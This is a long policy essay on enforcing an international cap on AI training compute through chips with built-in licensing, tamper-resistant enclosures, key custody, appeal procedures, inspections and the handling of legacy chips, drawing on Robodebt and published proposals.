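### Lessons from automated government decisions

Governments have already used computers to penalize people before any official examined the case. Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, discussed the problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In one of her examples, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. In translating the law into code, they in effect changed it without the public debate that such a change requires.

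Citron recommends that such systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so people can find out why they lost a benefit. People tend to trust a computer's answer even when they have reason to doubt it, so she would require hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on it. She would also have agencies test their software and let outsiders examine the code.

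Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without such protections. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual tax records. Where the figures differed, the system often spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, this averaging assigned them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden income while receiving benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

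The government recovered about A$750 million from some 380,000 people before it accepted that the averaging method was unlawful. It later repaid the money, along with A$112 million in compensation under a settlement that a court approved in 2021. A royal commission found in 2023 that tribunal members had rejected the method as early as 2017. The government did not appeal those rulings, which remained unpublished, and it kept using the method on everyone else.

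Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but it rested on a false assumption. A chip could make the same kind of mistake. If it kept its old count when it moved to a new job, it could sign an authentic log that was added correctly but showed the wrong total for that job. A reviewer who checked only the signature and the addition would reject the owner's appeal. Reviewers therefore need the power to question the rule itself and, if it is faulty, to correct it for every owner.

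### From the first notice to compensation

A correction path could combine Citron's recommendations with parts of the existing designs. The table gives one possible version for an agreement between two rival blocs. The time limits are examples.

| Step | Time limit | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a signed log | Immediately | The chip sends it to the owner and the review body |
| Grace period | Up to 48 hours, for missing evidence only | The firmware |
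| Temporary license | One day at a time, for at most five days | A duty office with staff from both blocs |
| Technical review | Three days | Engineers whom both blocs have approved |
| Decision with written reasons | Day five | One member from each bloc and a chair both accept |
| Restoration | Within hours of the decision | Whoever normally signs licenses or rulesets |
| Compensation | Within months | A fund paid for by states or chip owners |

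Suppose the example company's chips stop on day 60, after 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because they added up the receipts incorrectly. The notice would give the rule that stopped the run, the total the chips calculated, and the firmware version. The company could see at once that the total was too high and look for the extra operations.

A grace period suits an unanswered location check, but not a count that has reached the cap, because the chips would exceed the cap during the period. The example's chips can perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 48 hours, or 2 percent of the cap, so states could allow for this by setting the trigger slightly below the cap. But a company with 300,000 chips could use a fifth of the cap in the same time, so larger clusters would need a shorter period.

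The temporary license keeps the rest of the data center working. Even if the duty office wrongly allowed the disputed run as well, the 30,000 chips would perform at most 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in five days. That risk is acceptable for a run the company believes is at 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but large for one whose undisputed total is just below the cap.

Some owners might deliberately cause faults to collect temporary licenses. Comparing each owner's false triggers with the expected number would help to expose them. An owner of 30,000 chips should have about 29 false triggers in 96 days, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 45. A higher number would suggest defective hardware or abuse, either of which would justify an inspection.

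Scher and colleagues offer a model for choosing reviewers. Their draft allows inspections of suspected sites by teams that both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection have approved. But it limits these inspections to 20 a year in each state, and both members of the Executive Council must agree to each one. A review body with 200 cases a day would need a much faster procedure, with permanent staff and no vote for routine cases.

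The parties must also decide what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the chips stay locked, a rival bloc can prolong the stop by delaying its reviewer. If they restart automatically, the company's home bloc can end the stop by delaying its own reviewer. A compromise would be to restart single chips and small jobs automatically but keep a disputed run near the cap locked until the panel decides.

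Compensation gives the people who run the system a reason to reduce errors, provided that whoever caused the fault pays part of it. If a manufacturer's firmware stops 30,000 chips for a day, the lost computing is worth about $1.4 million at the assumed rent. The agreement would have to say whether the company using the chips can also claim for a delayed product launch, since that loss could be much larger and harder to calculate.

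### Evidence that does not expose secrets

A company that appeals may have to reveal more to a rival government than one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to pass everything it receives about compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American company that handed over its training code to prove its innocence would have to expect the Chinese government to receive a copy, and a Chinese company would have the same problem with the American government.

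Much of the useful evidence contains few secrets. Meter readings, license numbers and firmware versions can show that a chip stopped for the wrong reason without revealing the model. Receipts can show that a run used less than 10^26 FLOP. Petrie and Aarne want guarantee processors to have enough memory for months of logs, which would cover the whole example run.

A dispute about the workload itself is harder to settle, because reviewers have to learn what the chips calculated. Ansari describes a method in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights and a record of the training data. A reviewer can then repeat part of the run from one saved copy and check that it produces the next one. Both sides could run this check on a neutral cluster they trust and release only the result. They would have to prepare the cluster in advance, since rivals are unlikely to agree on one during a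 dispute.

A false tamper alarm can destroy evidence along with the keys, because without them the chip can no longer sign a statement about what happened. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips frequently send a signed message that all is well, and that a missing message should trigger an investigation. The last message would show when the chip was still working normally, and inspectors could examine the enclosure for signs of an attack. If the owner had also sent signed copies of the logs elsewhere, reviewers could still check what the chip had been computing.

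### Overrides and their risks

An owner who wins an appeal needs a way to unlock the chips. This is simple with an expiring license, because the authority can sign a new one with the key it already uses. It is harder with a ruleset. If the chips have recorded that a run reached 10^26 FLOP, the reviewers need an override that corrects the total or exempts the run, but the same override would let a cheater exceed the cap.

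An override conflicts with the original purpose of the hardware. The 2024 memo on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees calls for "no technically viable means to bypass the check" that leaves the chip usable, and an override is an official bypass. Someone could steal the override key, a government could force an official to use it, or an official could use it to help a favored company.

Splitting the key among several holders reduces the danger from any one of them. Suppose five states each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of their key. If any one key can sign an override, the chance that somebody could misuse an override is about 5 percent a year. If three must sign and the losses are independent, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. But the states could all keep their keys in devices with the same flaw, and then the losses would not be independent. Three governments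 could also agree to exempt one another's companies.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for more important firmware updates, and overrides could work the same way. One signature might unlock a single chip for a day, while three would be needed for a whole data center. To stop someone from unlocking a data center one chip at a time, the signing device could refuse to sign more than 300 single-chip overrides a day. Since each override would last only a day, no more than 300 chips could run on them at once, and 300 chips would need 26 years to reach the cap. The limit would still leave room for the 200 or so false triggers that occur worldwide each day. It would restrain a corrupt official who used the device, but not a thief who extracted the key from it.

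Time limits also depend on the chip that enforces them. If a faulty clock caused a chip to stop, an override that relies on the same clock might expire too early or never. The owner should get a replacement chip instead.

A public log would make favoritism easier to notice. Each entry could give the date, the reason, the number of chips and the states that signed. If companies in one country owned 40 percent of the chips but received 90 percent of the overrides, other states could demand an explanation. The chips could refuse any override without proof that it was in the log, much as some web browsers reject website certificates that are missing from public logs. However, the log would reveal when a company's data center was in trouble, and other states would discover misuse only after the chips had started working again. By then, a one-day override for 30,000 chips would have allowed enough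 computation to reach 1 percent of the cap.

None of these measures can restore a chip that has destroyed itself. Petrie and colleagues shield the tamper response from remote commands, so nobody can cancel it remotely. The owner can only ask for compensation. If every false trigger worldwide destroyed one $30,000 chip, a compensation fund would need about $2.2 billion a year, or $110 for each chip in use. States could raise that with a small charge on chip sales. But if a faulty batch of sensors destroyed all 30,000 chips in one data center, the owner might receive $900 million in compensation long before it could obtain new chips.

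## Protecting the mechanism against tampering

A successful attack on the mechanism can go unnoticed because the chip keeps running. If the attacker has the chip's secret key, the chip also keeps producing signed statements that every run is below the cap. A false trigger is easier to notice because it stops a data center from working.

If an agreement relies on the chips alone, an owner has to defeat the mechanism only once. Other states would then see only valid signatures, and their own chips would still hold them to the cap. An owner who deceives a human inspector has to deceive the next one too, and the next one may look at something else.

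The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model, while breaking the rules on training takes many. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could secretly connect clusters that appear to be separate. If ten 3,000-chip clusters exchanged gradients this way, without the receipts, the uncompromised chips would record ten runs of 10^25 FLOP instead of one run of 10^26.

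### Three kinds of owner

CNAS distinguishes three settings, which differ in how far a chip's owner would go to defeat the mechanism.

| Setting | What the owner might do | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Use an easy way around a rule, but not invest in an attack | Signed firmware and prompt security updates |
| Covertly adversarial | Attack the hardware if nobody is likely to find out | Hardware that shows signs of tampering, and inspectors who look for them |
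| Openly adversarial | Attack the hardware even if everybody finds out | Hardware that disables itself before the attack succeeds |

Petrie and Aarne treat companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. A company can tell only a few employees about an attack, since any of them might report it. Even so, dozens of Volkswagen employees helped make the changes that let its cars cheat emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret attack, and it may have helped design the hardware. If it decided to break the agreement openly, it could assign thousands and process chips as if on a production line.

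Verification needs protection only against covert attacks, because an owner who openly breaks the seals reveals the violation. Automatic enforcement also needs protection against open attacks, since the lock has to hold even when a state doesn't mind being caught. Imperfect protection would still give other states time to respond. If engineers could unlock 100 chips a day, they would need 300 days to unlock all 30,000 chips in the example.

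Ansari argues for a more modest standard, in which cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave evidence, as in the inspection of nuclear sites. A state laboratory can alter individual chips, but altering thousands one by one would probably be too expensive. This standard is sensible for verification, but evidence alone will not stop a state that has decided to leave the agreement.

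### Seals and enclosures

*Tamper-evident* hardware lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has interfered with it. *Tamper-responsive* hardware reacts to interference automatically, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that the response can range from deleting its secrets to self-destruction. CNAS calls an enclosure *tamper-proof* if nobody can get past it to modify the chip without also impairing the chip's operation.

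Tamper evidence is the easiest protection to provide. It could start with seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material, and it needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. People can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips without detection.

A tamper-responsive enclosure might work like this:

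1. A fine mesh of conductors runs through the enclosure's walls.
2. Sensors continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties. A battery keeps them working when the main power is off.
3. If someone damages the mesh, the measurements change and the sensors trigger the response.
4. To prevent further use, the response has to disable the chip permanently, for example by discharging capacitors into its circuits.

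Alternatively, the device could calculate its secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure would change them, and the device could no longer reproduce the key. This design needs no battery, but calculating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs it to start, perhaps to decrypt its firmware. Even then, one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could make all the chips usable again.

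Heat is a particular problem for AI chips. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure needs either a very thin wall between the chip and its cooler or openings for air or liquid. The fast links between chips must also pass through the wall.

If the enclosure surrounds a whole rack, ideally nobody would ever open it for repairs. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a rack of 72 chips would have about 14 interruptions a year, though not all would require opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the rack could keep working after several failures.

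An April 2025 count found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. At $100 per chip, a state could defeat the enclosures in the example's 30,000-chip data center for $3 million. At $100,000 per chip, it would pay $3 billion, more than three times the assumed price of the chips.

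### Repeated checks on one chip

Petrie's proposed security blocks would make the chip itself harder to alter. The main attacker he considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Designers could place the security circuits so close to the chip's working circuits that any alteration would risk ruining the chip.

Suppose an attacker has to alter 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks, and each alteration has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the chip. About one chip in 150 would survive, so the attacker would need about 4.5 million chips to end up with 30,000 working ones.

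This calculation assumes that the attacker must defeat each block separately. A design mistake shared by all the blocks could let the attacker defeat them all at once, so Petrie would vary both their design and their physical layout.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defenses against deliberately caused errors and eavesdropping on the circuits. Even if each block had five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors, though the larger blocks would be harder to fit into the layout.

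### What commercial hardware can withstand

Many current processors have a trusted execution environment, a secure mode that isolates a program and can attest to what is running. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that someone with physical access to a server can use against these secure modes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a description of it as cheap, simple, and effective against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Two attacks published a month earlier had worked only on servers with older memory.

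The researchers attacked Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's AI chips rely on those processors for part of their attestation, so the attack breaks that attestation too, according to the researchers in SecurityWeek.

Intel replied to *TEE.fail* (2025) that the physical attacks it describes remain out of scope. SecurityWeek reported the same response from AMD. Security expert Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

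An agreement between rivals has to treat the owner of the building as a possible attacker, whatever the makers promised their customers. Six months before TEE.fail, Petrie and Aarne judged that software relying on these secure modes was probably not safe from sophisticated owners with unrestricted access. More owners could carry out a cheap attack. Such software could still support an early agreement if guards, cameras and seals kept owners from reaching the servers unobserved.

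MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes this approach further, with a design that needs no chips trusted by both sides. Devices attached to the network cables would record the traffic, and guards and inspectors would check that the equipment was installed correctly. This avoids the hardest problems of chip security, but it produces evidence for people to evaluate and does not stop a chip.

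### Design and manufacture under rival supervision

Ansari considers a flaw planted in the factory more serious than attacks on finished chips, because it could affect an entire production run. A state could also introduce a weakness during design. As a precedent, Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

They suggest that rival states design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. This is especially important for enclosures, because reviewers can't prove an enclosure secure the way they can mathematically prove code correct. If the states can't cooperate closely, they could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them secure. But neither bloc could safely supply the other's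 guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw might let the supplier shut down its rival's data centers.

During production, staff from each bloc would watch the factory, and machines would make only the approved design. Independent laboratories would test every guarantee processor. They would also examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, by triggering the tamper response and comparing detailed images of the chip with the design. If a saboteur planted 1,000 flawed devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 100 flawed devices, the chance would be about 10 percent, and the tests would still have to recognize the flaw.

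Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random assortment of devices, so that a saboteur could not buy the whole flawed batch. If 3,000 of 3 million chips were flawed, a buyer of 30,000 would receive about 30 flawed ones. That would be far too few to train a large model on their own, but enough to steal one or connect separate clusters.

### Custody of the keys

An attacker who steals the key that signs licenses does not need to tamper with the hardware, because every chip that trusts the key will accept the attacker's licenses. Keeping backups of the key protects against losing it but creates more places from which it can be stolen.

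Petrie would keep keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. If a license requires signatures from any three of five keys, the system survives the theft or loss of any two.

He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. This would work particularly well with the random assortment of devices. If the world's chips came in 100 equal batches, a data center with 30,000 chips would have about 300 from each. One stolen batch key would free only about 300 of the data center's chips, which would take 26 years to reach the cap. The parties would have to store the batch keys separately, or one break-in could expose them all.

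Having many batches conflicts with another of Petrie's recommendations. He wants the public key in the chip's wiring, because someone could write the wrong key into fuses after manufacture. But the wiring comes from a pattern that the factory uses for many chips, so every new key would require changing the pattern.

A separate risk is that an owner could extract a chip's own secret key and sign false receipts for that chip. Petrie and Aarne add that in their encrypted clusters, a compromised device could read or imitate messages from the chips that send it data.

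### Signatures that must outlast the chip

Nobody can replace a public key in a chip's wiring, so the signature scheme must stay secure for as long as the chip works. If designers choose a scheme in 2027, take one to four years to build it into chips, and expect each chip to last five years, the scheme would have to stay secure until sometime between 2033 and 2036. If someone learned to forge signatures before then, a cheating owner could produce new licenses, and expiry dates would no longer help. Chips that keep the scheme in firmware could receive a better one, but a cheating owner would refuse the update.

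Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. A common replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Petrie cautions that experts are still reviewing the quantum-resistant schemes. In the 2022 paper *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that was then a finalist in the US government's competition for quantum-resistant standards.

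In 2024 the US standards agency NIST approved SLH-DSA as a backup for ML-DSA. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions (the method behind digital fingerprints) instead of lattices, so a new attack on lattices would probably not affect it.

Rivals may also find it hard to agree on a signature scheme, because a state that knew of an unpublished weakness could accept the scheme and forge signatures later. China would have reason to suspect any scheme the United States recommended, and the United States would have to wonder whether Chinese researchers had found unpublished weaknesses.

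Petrie's proposal to mix several schemes on one chip reduces this danger, because no single discovery would open every block. Suppose the 10,000 blocks are divided equally among five schemes. If someone breaks one scheme, an attacker who needs to defeat 5,000 blocks must still physically alter 3,000. At the earlier risk of 0.1 percent per alteration, about one chip in 20 would survive, compared with one in 150 before any break. After a second break, more than one in three would survive. Mixing would give the parties time to replace the chips, but only if they learned of the first break.

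Firmware and receipts need the same protection. Anyone who could forge a firmware signature could remove the rules from a guarantee processor without touching its enclosure. To make this harder, the processor could require valid signatures under several schemes before accepting an update.

### How long the work would take

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers development by leading chip firms. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated the separate pieces:

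| Task | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers | 2 to 10 person-years of work, ready to deploy in 1 to 3 years |
| New guarantee processor design | 10 to 40 person-years of work |
| Building the mechanism into all leading chips | 1 to 4 years |
| Replacing older chips in the most advanced AI work | A further 2.7 to 3.9 years |

The last two steps together take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, built-in protection would become standard in the most advanced work between 2030 and 2034. If someone found a promising way to build an enclosure that could withstand an open attack by a state, Petrie and Aarne would leave that work to a separate project.

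### What inspectors must still do

Aarne and Petrie say that an agreement could do without a chip registry, and therefore without most inspections, only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, they blocked every violation, and nobody was worried about chips without the mechanism. They consider these conditions very unlikely to be met when states first rely on the hardware.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors could arrive at short notice and at random times, choose chips by their identity numbers, and check them for tampering. If an owner had tampered with 3,000 of 30,000 chips, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the owner had tampered with only 30, the inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

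Inspectors would also have to visit often enough to interrupt a forbidden run. The table gives the chance of at least one visit before an owner with unlocked chips reaches 10^26 FLOP, assuming visits are completely unpredictable.

| Average time between visits | 30,000 chips (96 days) | 300,000 chips (10 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Over 99% | 75% |
| 1 month | 96% | 27% |
| 3 months | 66% | 10% |
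| 1 year | 23% | 3% |

Monthly visits would therefore be reasonable for the data center in the example, while one with 300,000 chips would need permanent staff or constant video surveillance. Inspectors who came too late to prevent the training could still find broken seals, and that risk might deter an owner who feared exposure, but the forbidden model would already exist.

Aarne and Petrie would make inspection more effective by having the devices record when they were off, since an owner might switch chips off to tamper with them. The owner would have to explain each gap. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as broken and then use it in secret.

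Intact seals would not reveal a stolen key, a broken signature scheme or a flaw introduced at the factory. To detect these problems, inspectors could compare the receipts with the data center's power use and check that chips stop when their licenses expire. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them, and a compromised chip might do the same during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore remove a few chips at each visit, test them under conditions the owner cannot predict, and dismantle some.

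## Dealing with chips that lack the mechanism

Every AI chip in use today is a legacy chip, made without the enforcement mechanism. Legacy chips have no seals for inspectors to check, no receipts for them to read, and nothing to stop a training run at 10^26 FLOP. An agreement would have to deal with them from its first day, because they would be the only chips in use.

### How many there are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026. It had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company and 15 percent to identified facilities.

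The unit is apparently the H100-equivalent, not the physical chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it from each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives almost the same total, about 20 million H100-equivalents, for all chips sold by the end of 2025. Probably only about 16 million of those were running. The rest were still on their way into data centers, the stage at which an owner could most easily divert them.

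The 15 percent figure is out of date. It matches a count from late 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large sites, all in the United States. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the share at about 27 percent by July 2026, though that count included sites still under construction. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent, across 86 sites. Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images, permits and other public sources, and had no power to enter a building.

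The 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company would fill 150 data centers the size of the one in the example. Most of these chips are probably not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would still fill 33 such data centers, but it is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. A million chips scattered among thousands of small owners could not train one large model.

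Knowing who owns a chip, however, doesn't tell us where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and it leaves out chips smuggled into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the difference would pay for at most 107,000 chips, enough for three and a half of the example's data centers. Smuggling is a likely explanation for the gap, but trade records alone can't prove it.

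The 30,000 chips in the example are 0.15 percent of 20.2 million, so a census could find 99.8 percent of the world's chips and still miss enough to reach the cap in 96 days.

### Counting, updating and enclosing them

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census based on the chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips and already have to keep records for export controls. Five US companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

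The last few percent would be much harder. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may build the chips into servers and sell them on. Officials would therefore have to follow serial numbers from buyer to buyer, and a government could press companies on its territory to falsify their records. Even China's share is unclear. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the total, while Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in China. The two figures come from different methods, and the first excludes smuggled chips.

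Aarne and Petrie accept that no census could prove that a government has no secret data center. They would aim to reduce the computing power left unaccounted for until it mattered no more than other uncontrolled sources, such as gaming cards. Somebody would still have to decide when the amount was small enough.

Once officials know where the chips are, the makers could add licensing to some of them through a firmware update, in the best case within a year. It is unclear how many existing chips have the security features this requires. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would each have to write a version for their own chips, and Google's TPUs alone amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Owners could also decline to install the update, so inspectors would have to find out which chips had it and judge whether a refusal had a technical reason or was suspicious.

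A retrofit offers stronger protection. Aarne and Petrie hope that the makers could recall "some fraction" of the chips after the census and add guarantee processors and enclosures. The simplest enclosures might be ready for existing data centers in one to three years. For new chips, Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative security cost of 5 to 10 percent. At 5 percent of $30,000, or $1,500 per chip, a retrofit would cost $45 million for the example's data center and about $30 billion for 20.2 million H100s. The real cost would probably be higher, because engineers would be working on racks that were not designed for a retrofit. Before sealing in each chip, they would also have to make sure that the owner had not altered it.

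### Gathering, buying or outlasting them

States could leave the chips as they are and supervise the buildings that house them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident in this regime, but not for older chips that lack built-in security. For those, inspectors would have to rely on cameras, power meters and network monitors outside the chip, and it is an open question whether these methods cover every case.

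Companies have already gathered many of the chips at large sites for commercial reasons. Inspectors at the 86 sites Epoch AI tracks could supervise about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power without moving any chips. At 20 inspectors per site, that would take 1,720 people. The remaining 56 percent is spread across more sites, which are smaller, so each inspector there would cover fewer chips. At every site, people would have to decide whether the measured activity matched the work the owner had declared, and how much doubt justified a shutdown.

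Buying the chips back would be expensive. At $30,000 each, the 4.5 million untraced chips would cost $135 billion, and all 20.2 million would cost $606 billion. Old chips also keep their value while computing power is scarce. According to Epoch AI, rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Owners of secret clusters are the least likely to sell, but a buyback might work for small, aging clusters that are not worth a retrofit or an inspector. Officials would have to set a price and watch the chips being destroyed.

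The cheapest option is to wait until the chips wear out or become too costly to run. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifetime is disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Officials would need proof of destruction before removing a retired chip from the register.

### When equipped chips would dominate

How far waiting would help depends on how fast the stock grows. It tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, buyers would add 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to about 53 million.

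Suppose every new AI chip carries the mechanism from January 2027, and a fifth of all chips in use retire each year. The retirement rate is an assumption, since no reliable figure exists. The table shows the legacy share if yearly sales stay at the 2026 level and if they keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| End of | Legacy chips left (H100-equivalents) | Legacy share, constant sales | Legacy share, growing sales |
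|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 42 million | 56% | 34% |
| 2028 | 34 million | 36% | 11% |
| 2029 | 27 million | 25% | 4% |
| 2030 | 22 million | 18% | 1% |
| 2031 | 17 million | 14% | 0.4% |

Chips with the mechanism would make up most of the stock within two years even if sales stopped growing. The last column is an extreme case, because Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last long without a transformation of the economy.

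The share falls much faster than the number of legacy chips. At the end of 2031, 17 million H100-equivalents of legacy chips would remain, enough for about 580 data centers like the one in the example. If only a tenth of the chips retired each year, 31 million would remain. Legacy chips would by then matter little for commercial AI, but a state that wanted to break the cap would need only a tiny fraction of them.

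The starting date is also optimistic, since building the mechanism into all leading chips could take up to four years. If manufacturers began two years later, in January 2029, the legacy stock would have grown to 93 million with constant sales, or to about 306 million with growing sales. Starting early would therefore limit the problem more than retiring chips early. As one measure of the pace of sales, Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped as much computing power in one quarter of 2026 as 67 of the example's data centers contain.

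### Where detection breaks down

Inspectors can supervise only the data centers they know about. To find the others, governments would combine records and informants with satellite images, which can be taken without the permission of the country being photographed. The main clue in these images is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need.

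| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Why it does or does not stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Rare on a building of only about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning |

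The 10-megawatt figure depends on one test of an automatic image classifier, which recognized every data center above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is too small to establish an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are less helpful. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An owner can also avoid the utility's records by generating power on site. If owners deliberately conceal facilities in this way, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Seismic sensors can detect underground machinery, but somebody has to place them near the site, so they are useful only for checking places already under suspicion.

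The example's 30,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts, well above the limit. A site with 1,000 chips would be below it, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is a reasonable margin of safety today, but it would not last if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the estimated rate MIRI cites. In three years, the same 1,000 chips could match the abilities produced by today's 10^26 FLOP run in 107 days. States could lower the cap to keep up, but they would then be banning runs they could no longer detect. The strictest draft, with its ban at 10^24 FLOP, would have this problem from the start, because 1,000 chips reach that total in 29 days.

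Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail before either the supervision of known chips or the tracking of new ones. They add that if states could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. That search would still have to succeed against owners who had known for months or years that an agreement was coming.

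### Consumer cards and chips from outside

A census of data center chips would leave out gaming cards. According to Aarne and Petrie, the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data center chips, and arguably offer more computing for the money, but large companies avoid them for legal and practical reasons. If each card did a quarter of the useful work of the example's chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days would take 120,000 cards, and more if slow connections between them slowed them down. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to show that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. A small tax on fast networking features could also encourage manufacturers to make cards that are hard to combine, much as game consoles are designed to make it hard to run arbitrary software.

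Aarne and Petrie consider small numbers of gaming cards a minor threat, because a malicious user probably could not obtain a powerful model to run on them. This assumes that developers keep the weights secret. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A cap on training would not prevent such misuse even if every gaming card enforced it. Recalling the cards already sold would also be impractical, so Aarne and Petrie would leave this danger to the police and intelligence agencies.

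Chips made outside the agreement are a different problem, because the supply could keep growing. A secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible today. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms produce the fast memory AI chips need. With so few suppliers, inspectors could watch them all, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, older and simpler factories would become good enough, but even those would be easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

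A state that stayed out of the agreement would not need to hide its factories. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance. Its data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned size of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 7 percent is about 98,000, more than three times the capacity in the example. An agreement without China could restrict sales of manufacturing equipment to Huawei's suppliers, but it could not put a cap in Huawei's chips.

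### Establishing what a legacy chip has done

Suppose inspectors follow a tip to an unregistered warehouse and find 30,000 legacy chips. Possessing them may break the agreement, but inspectors couldn't tell from the chips or the electricity bills whether the warehouse had been used to train one large model or many small ones. They would have to question the staff and look for saved weights and training logs, which the owner could have deleted.

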